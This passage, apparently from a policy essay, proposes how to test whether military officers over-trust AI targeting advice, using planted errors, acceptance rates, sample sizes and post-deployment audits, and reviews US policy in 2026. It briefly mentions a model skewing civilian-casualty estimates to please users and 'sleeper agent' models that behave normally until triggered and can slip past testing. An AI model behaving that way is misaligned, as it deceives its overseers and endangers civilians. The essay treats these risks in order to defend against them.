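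Planted errors should resemble mistakes the model really makes or an enemy might cause, and some should be omissions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several such mistakes in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An enemy could feed the system spoofed sensor data. A model could lower its estimate of civilian casualties because the user seems to want the strike, or favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm.

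The time limit should be based on the headquarters' plans. If commanders intend to use the time the software saves to process three times as many targets, officers in the test should face three times as many. A test that gives them an hour for a case they will have five minutes to decide in wartime would measure their skill but not their likely performance.

The West Point experiment is a useful example of random assignment, but it also had participants record an answer before seeing the system's advice. Copying that step could distort the result, because answering first can itself reduce over-reliance. Testers should require a first answer only if the real display will also require one. Otherwise, they should use the unaided condition for comparison.

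### Three measures

The results need at least three figures:

- **Rate of accepting wrong advice:** the wrong recommendations that officers accepted, divided by all the wrong recommendations they received.
- **Rate of rejecting right advice:** the right recommendations that officers rejected, divided by all the right recommendations they received.
- **Gain over unaided accuracy:** accuracy with the model as it is, minus accuracy without it. A negative figure means the model does harm.

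Dividing accepted errors by all trials, as the cadet study did in its headline figures, would understate over-reliance. The first two rates, unlike *u* and *o* in the accuracy formula, can be calculated without knowing the officer's first answer.

Overall accuracy in the planted-error sessions means little, because testers have made errors far more common than they would normally be. The rate of accepting wrong advice still helps to predict performance in ordinary use. Suppose officers alone are right in 75 per cent of two-way decisions, and the model is right in 180 of 200 cases. Two displays for the same model might then perform like this:

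| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right advice rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Accuracy with the model | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| Gain over unaided accuracy | 14.5 points | 9.5 points |

Officers make more right decisions overall with display A, so a test that measured only accuracy would always favour it. But they also accept three times as many wrong recommendations as they do with display B. With display B, they accept eight fewer wrong recommendations but reject 18 more right ones. Display B is the better choice if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

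### How many errors to plant

Suppose officers catch exactly 95 per cent of wrong recommendations. Their chance of catching all of *n* independent errors is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.8 per cent for 59. Officers with a lower catch rate would be even less likely to manage it. If officers catch all 59, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true catch rate is at least 95 per cent. Other claims need different numbers:

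| Catch rate to establish, with 95% confidence | Errors needed if officers miss none | Errors needed if officers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test is hard to pass. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and a group that did the same would catch all 59 planted errors less than 1 per cent of the time. Even officers who catch 99 per cent of errors would miss at least one of the 59 about 45 per cent of the time. If testers planted 93 errors and allowed one miss, those officers would fail only about 24 per cent of the time. Testers have to choose how many misses to allow in advance, because extending a test until the officers pass would invalidate the confidence figure.

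Planting errors in the test cases would take far less time than waiting for natural ones. If the model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, officers would need to decide about 5,900 cases to encounter 59 errors, which would take more than 980 hours at ten minutes per case. With an error planted in every fifth case, they would need 295 cases, or about 49 hours. Split among twenty officers, that is about two and a half hours each.

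However, 59 errors shared among 20 officers are not fully independent. A careless officer is likely to miss several, and an error that is hard for one officer is probably hard for the next. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the count:

Effective number of errors = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *m* is the number of errors each officer judges, and *r* is how strongly one officer's results resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 20 officers judge three errors each and *r* is 0.2, the 60 errors provide about as much evidence as 43 independent ones. That is enough to claim a catch rate of 90 per cent, but to claim 95 per cent testers would need about 83 errors instead of 60. Showing every officer the same invented fact would reduce the amount of independent evidence further.

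### When people know they are being tested

Officers who know that a fifth of the cases contain errors will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary day, so an announced test shows the best they can do. To measure their usual performance, testers could plant errors in routine work over several months and tell officers only that this happens from time to time. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. If officers catch 95 per cent of errors in announced tests and 70 per cent in routine work, plans should use the 70 per cent figure.

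Planting false intelligence in real work is dangerous, as the report on the Chinese ship suggests. Testers would need a way to withdraw each planted item before it left the office, and they should never plant any in advice about live strikes.

A model can also behave differently in testing than in use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular condition triggers them. Research suggests that such behaviour can persist despite safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. A test of the model and its users together could easily miss it too, because the trigger might never occur. But officers who routinely compare the model's advice with an independent source have some chance of catching the resulting error, whatever its cause.

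### After the system enters service

The rate at which officers catch a model's errors applies to the combination of model, display and workload tested. It can fall even when a new model is better, since officers who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them. A retest on the first day after an update would miss this decline, so testers should repeat it after some weeks of normal use. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 85 per cent, they would need about 140 independent planted errors with each version of the model.

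Testers would also need to know that the model had changed. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers who were notified of a change would have a reason to retest. The memorandum also orders agencies to adopt the newest models from several suppliers more quickly, so they may have to retest often.

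Between tests, the system can record each recommendation, the model version, the sources the user opened, the time taken and the final decision. The rate at which officers override the model is hard to interpret. If it falls from 8 to 3 per cent in six months, the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

A random audit of accepted recommendations can help distinguish the two. Auditors who examine only overrides will miss the errors that users accepted. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen acceptances against independent evidence and find no errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all accepted recommendations are wrong.

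Near misses are worth recording in full because they show which check worked. The public still does not know how officials found the error in the ship incident, so other headquarters cannot copy the check. Analysts will report such incidents only if admitting a mistake does not usually lead to punishment.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to keep the model's written reasoning. That could help an investigator see where an answer went wrong, if the written steps reflect how the model reached it. They accept that the steps may not always do so, and suggest that suppliers could have to declare the limits.

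### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and the services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. After the first operational tests, officials must monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. The directive defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so it covers a weapon whose crew trusts a wrong label too readily.

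Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these rules do not cover AI decision support systems, even though such systems now shape decisions to kill. They attribute the gap to a mistaken assumption that software preserves human judgment if it only informs the use of force. In their view, a system that analyses the intelligence and ranks the options narrows the choice before a person makes it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, require careful human review of every such target, and have lawyers review decision support systems as a means or method of warfare.

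The text of the directive largely supports their reading. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that identify possible targets, cue them to an operator or rank selected ones. The directive therefore covers Patriot's automatic identification. It probably does not cover separate software that produces a target list for another weapon, even if the officer's task is much the same. The boundary is uncertain because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a Pentagon dictionary. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes that it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall. A chatbot that summarises intelligence seems clearly outside the directive.

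The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, also cover decision support. They say that every AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. A general-purpose language model is hard to fit to that standard because its users can ask it anything. The principles also set no test procedure or pass mark. Extending the directive to decision support would not supply a pass mark, because the directive does not specify how often operators may accept a wrong recommendation.

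### What changed in 2026

Two sets of changes were under way in 2026, but neither appears to have closed the gap by early December. A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national security AI and a general policy on AI in national security systems. Either the methods or the policy could cover decision support without a change to the directive.

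US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to express concern about a rapid rewrite. He asked what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up deployment, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Congress had already included nearly two dozen AI provisions in its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, and many of them aim to speed up adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The act also creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating AI, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention a team that will develop a standard framework for assessing models. Those officials could require tests of models and users together, but they have yet to write the standards.

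The bill for 2027 goes further. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would turn the directive's review process into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Wording proposed by a House subcommittee addresses the gap most directly. It covers software for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

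The bill has moved slowly, partly for unrelated reasons. In July, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that a dispute over the Iran war had stopped it in the Senate. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still a committee text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). There is no sign that the bill has since become law.

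### The case against more requirements

In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight. Delay can lead to deaths. If a model helps officers recognise civilian buildings that they would otherwise strike, they keep using a worse method during every extra month of testing. Suppliers also replace models so often that a model could be out of use before a year-long approval process ends.

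"Decision support" includes weather forecasts and maps as well as target lists, and testing all of them to the standard used for missiles would waste effort needed for the dangerous systems. A new rule could also become a formality, or commanders could bypass it, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike.

These are good reasons to avoid one long approval process for every kind of software, but much weaker reasons not to measure how users respond to advice about whom to attack. A test with 83 planted errors, one in every five cases, would take about 70 hours of officers' time at ten minutes a case, plus preparation. The Pentagon could require such a test for target recommendations and intelligence reports that lead to the use of force, and exempt travel forms. It could also let urgent systems enter limited service while testing continues, which would reduce the harm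 from delay. In its memorandum, the White House objects to bureaucracy but also calls for "rigorous" measures to test and validate AI, so its objection need not rule this out.

The Senate committee's draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.
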